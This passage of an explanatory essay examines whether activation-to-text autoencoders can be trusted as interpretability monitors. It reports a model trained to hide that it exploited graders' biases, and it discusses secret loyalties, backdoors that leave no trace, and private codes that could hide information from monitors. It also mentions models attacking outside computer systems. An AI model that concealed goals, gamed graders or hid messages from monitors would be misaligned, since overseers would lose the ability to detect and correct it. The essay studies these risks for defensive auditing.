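A good round trip shows that the text carries a lot of information about the activation. It doesn't show that the text means what a reader takes it to mean. Suppose an activation has only two possible states, one for "this is a test" and one for "this is a real user". Two very different pairs of translators could both get a perfect score:

| Translators | Text for the "test" state | Text for the "real user" state | Rebuilt activation |
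|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful pair | "a test" | "a real user" | correct |
| Swapped pair | "a real user" | "a test" | correct |

The reconstructor in the swapped pair has learned to read "a test" as "a real user", so nothing is lost. Only the human reader gets it wrong. In general, let V be the verbalizer, R the reconstructor and π any reversible way of exchanging texts for other texts. If V's output passes through π and the reconstructor first undoes π, then

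R(π⁻¹(π(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

The error is the same for every such code, so reducing it can't favour plain English over any of them. Similarly, the theorem decompress(compress(file)) = file holds even for functions that don't compress anything.

CompCert's theorem is stronger because people wrote down what C and assembly mean, and the compiler has to follow both definitions. Nobody has defined what an activation means, and the autoencoder's main training involves neither a definition of English nor people who understand it.

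The first round of training on summaries and the penalty for drifting away from ordinary language keep the explanations readable. In early trials without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text while their scores went up. The researchers think enough further training would probably turn the explanations into a private code even with the summaries, although they haven't seen this happen.

The researchers also tested directly for hidden codes. A verbalizer that chose between two synonyms at 20 places could send any of about a million (2²⁰) messages without changing the apparent meaning. Rewording the text would scramble such a message. They reworded explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French, and the score fell only slightly after each change. This is good evidence against a code in the wording or the order.

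A code in the content could survive these changes. If "white jacket" stood for something unrelated to clothing, the French version would still mention a white jacket. Removing contradictory claims or cutting an explanation to two or three sentences did lower the score substantially, and the drop may have grown late in training. The researchers attribute the drop to lost information, which is plausible, but removing a code hidden in the false details would also lower the score.

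Two results make a large hidden code less likely. Deleting a false claim worsened the reconstruction more when the claim was related to the text, so many false details seem to be nearly right rather than arbitrary signals. The editing experiments are stronger evidence. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty", the model's behaviour changed as the ordinary meanings of the words would predict. If the translators had swapped the meanings of the two words, the edit would have had the opposite effect. But each experiment tests only a few words in one setting.

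### Translators copied from the suspect

Later accounts of Thompson's attack include a disassembler that hid the malicious code from anyone reading the binary. The autoencoder raises a similar worry, because both translators start as copies of the model being inspected. The published experiments don't settle how serious the problem is, so the comparison rests largely on argument.

As in Thompson's example, the system being inspected helps produce the tool used to inspect it. If a model has a secret loyalty and tends not to reveal it, a verbalizer made from that model might start with the same tendency. This could happen without anyone tampering with the verbalizer, whereas Thompson's disassembler had to be tampered with.

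Unlike Thompson's disassembler, the verbalizer is rewarded in training for including whatever helps to rebuild the activation. This pressure is strong for things that affect many activations and weak for rare ones. If the trace of a secret loyalty accounted for a thousandth of the variance, leaving it out would lower the score by at most 0.001, for example from 0.700 to 0.699. A backdoor that stays inactive on all the training text might leave no trace there, in which case training wouldn't reward the verbalizer for describing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model can't describe its own trigger, even when simpler tools can detect it in the model's activations.

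The auditing game is somewhat reassuring. Its developers had trained the model to conceal that it was exploiting the graders' biases, but the verbalizer copied from it wrote about those biases anyway. However, the model had only been trained to hide them from users, not from an autoencoder.

The game also shows why copies are useful. The model had learned about the biases from documents describing an invented Oxford study. The autoencoder's own training text didn't contain these documents, yet some explanations named Oxford, because the verbalizer started as a copy of the model, which had already learned about the study. A translator built from another company's model wouldn't have known about it. The drawback is that a reader can't tell whether a detail comes from the activation or from the verbalizer's memory. This matters a great deal for finding out why the model did something at a particular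 moment, but hardly at all for finding out what it has learned, since the memory is the model's own.

Independently built translators would probably help against concealment because, like Wheeler's second compiler, they are unlikely to share the suspect's hidden tendencies. But any verbalizer and reconstructor that train together can still develop a private code. To look for one, researchers could train two pairs separately, starting from summaries by different authors, and give each reconstructor the other pair's explanations. A large drop in the score would suggest that a pair relies on its own conventions. Wheeler's test compares two files that should match bit for bit. This test would be much less decisive, because two honest translators will describe the same activation in different words.

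An older version of the same model might be a practical compromise as the translator. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an autoencoder trained for one version seems to work on others, though they didn't study this carefully. A translator made before the suspect stage of training couldn't have learned to conceal during that stage. It would also lack whatever the model learned then, so auditors would do best to use translators from before and after that stage and investigate where the translations differ.

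### A second line of defence

In May, the method also required too much compute for large-scale monitoring during training, according to Anthropic, which was working to make it more efficient. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so covering every token of a conversation becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens.

By December the company's priorities had moved further towards such uses. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full account of how neural networks work, but now gives more weight to research that can help with safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Another is that Anthropic has had to investigate real incidents, including attacks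 by its models on outside computer systems, and wants to know what led to them.

According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Using them in monitors is still reasonable, because people can check an alarm by other means, as they did with the Russian answers. Even a translator that is often wrong can therefore be useful. When a monitor raises no alarm, people learn much less, because they don't know what the explanations leave out. AISI judges that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning, so the less models write down, the more their overseers will have to rely on tools with this weakness.
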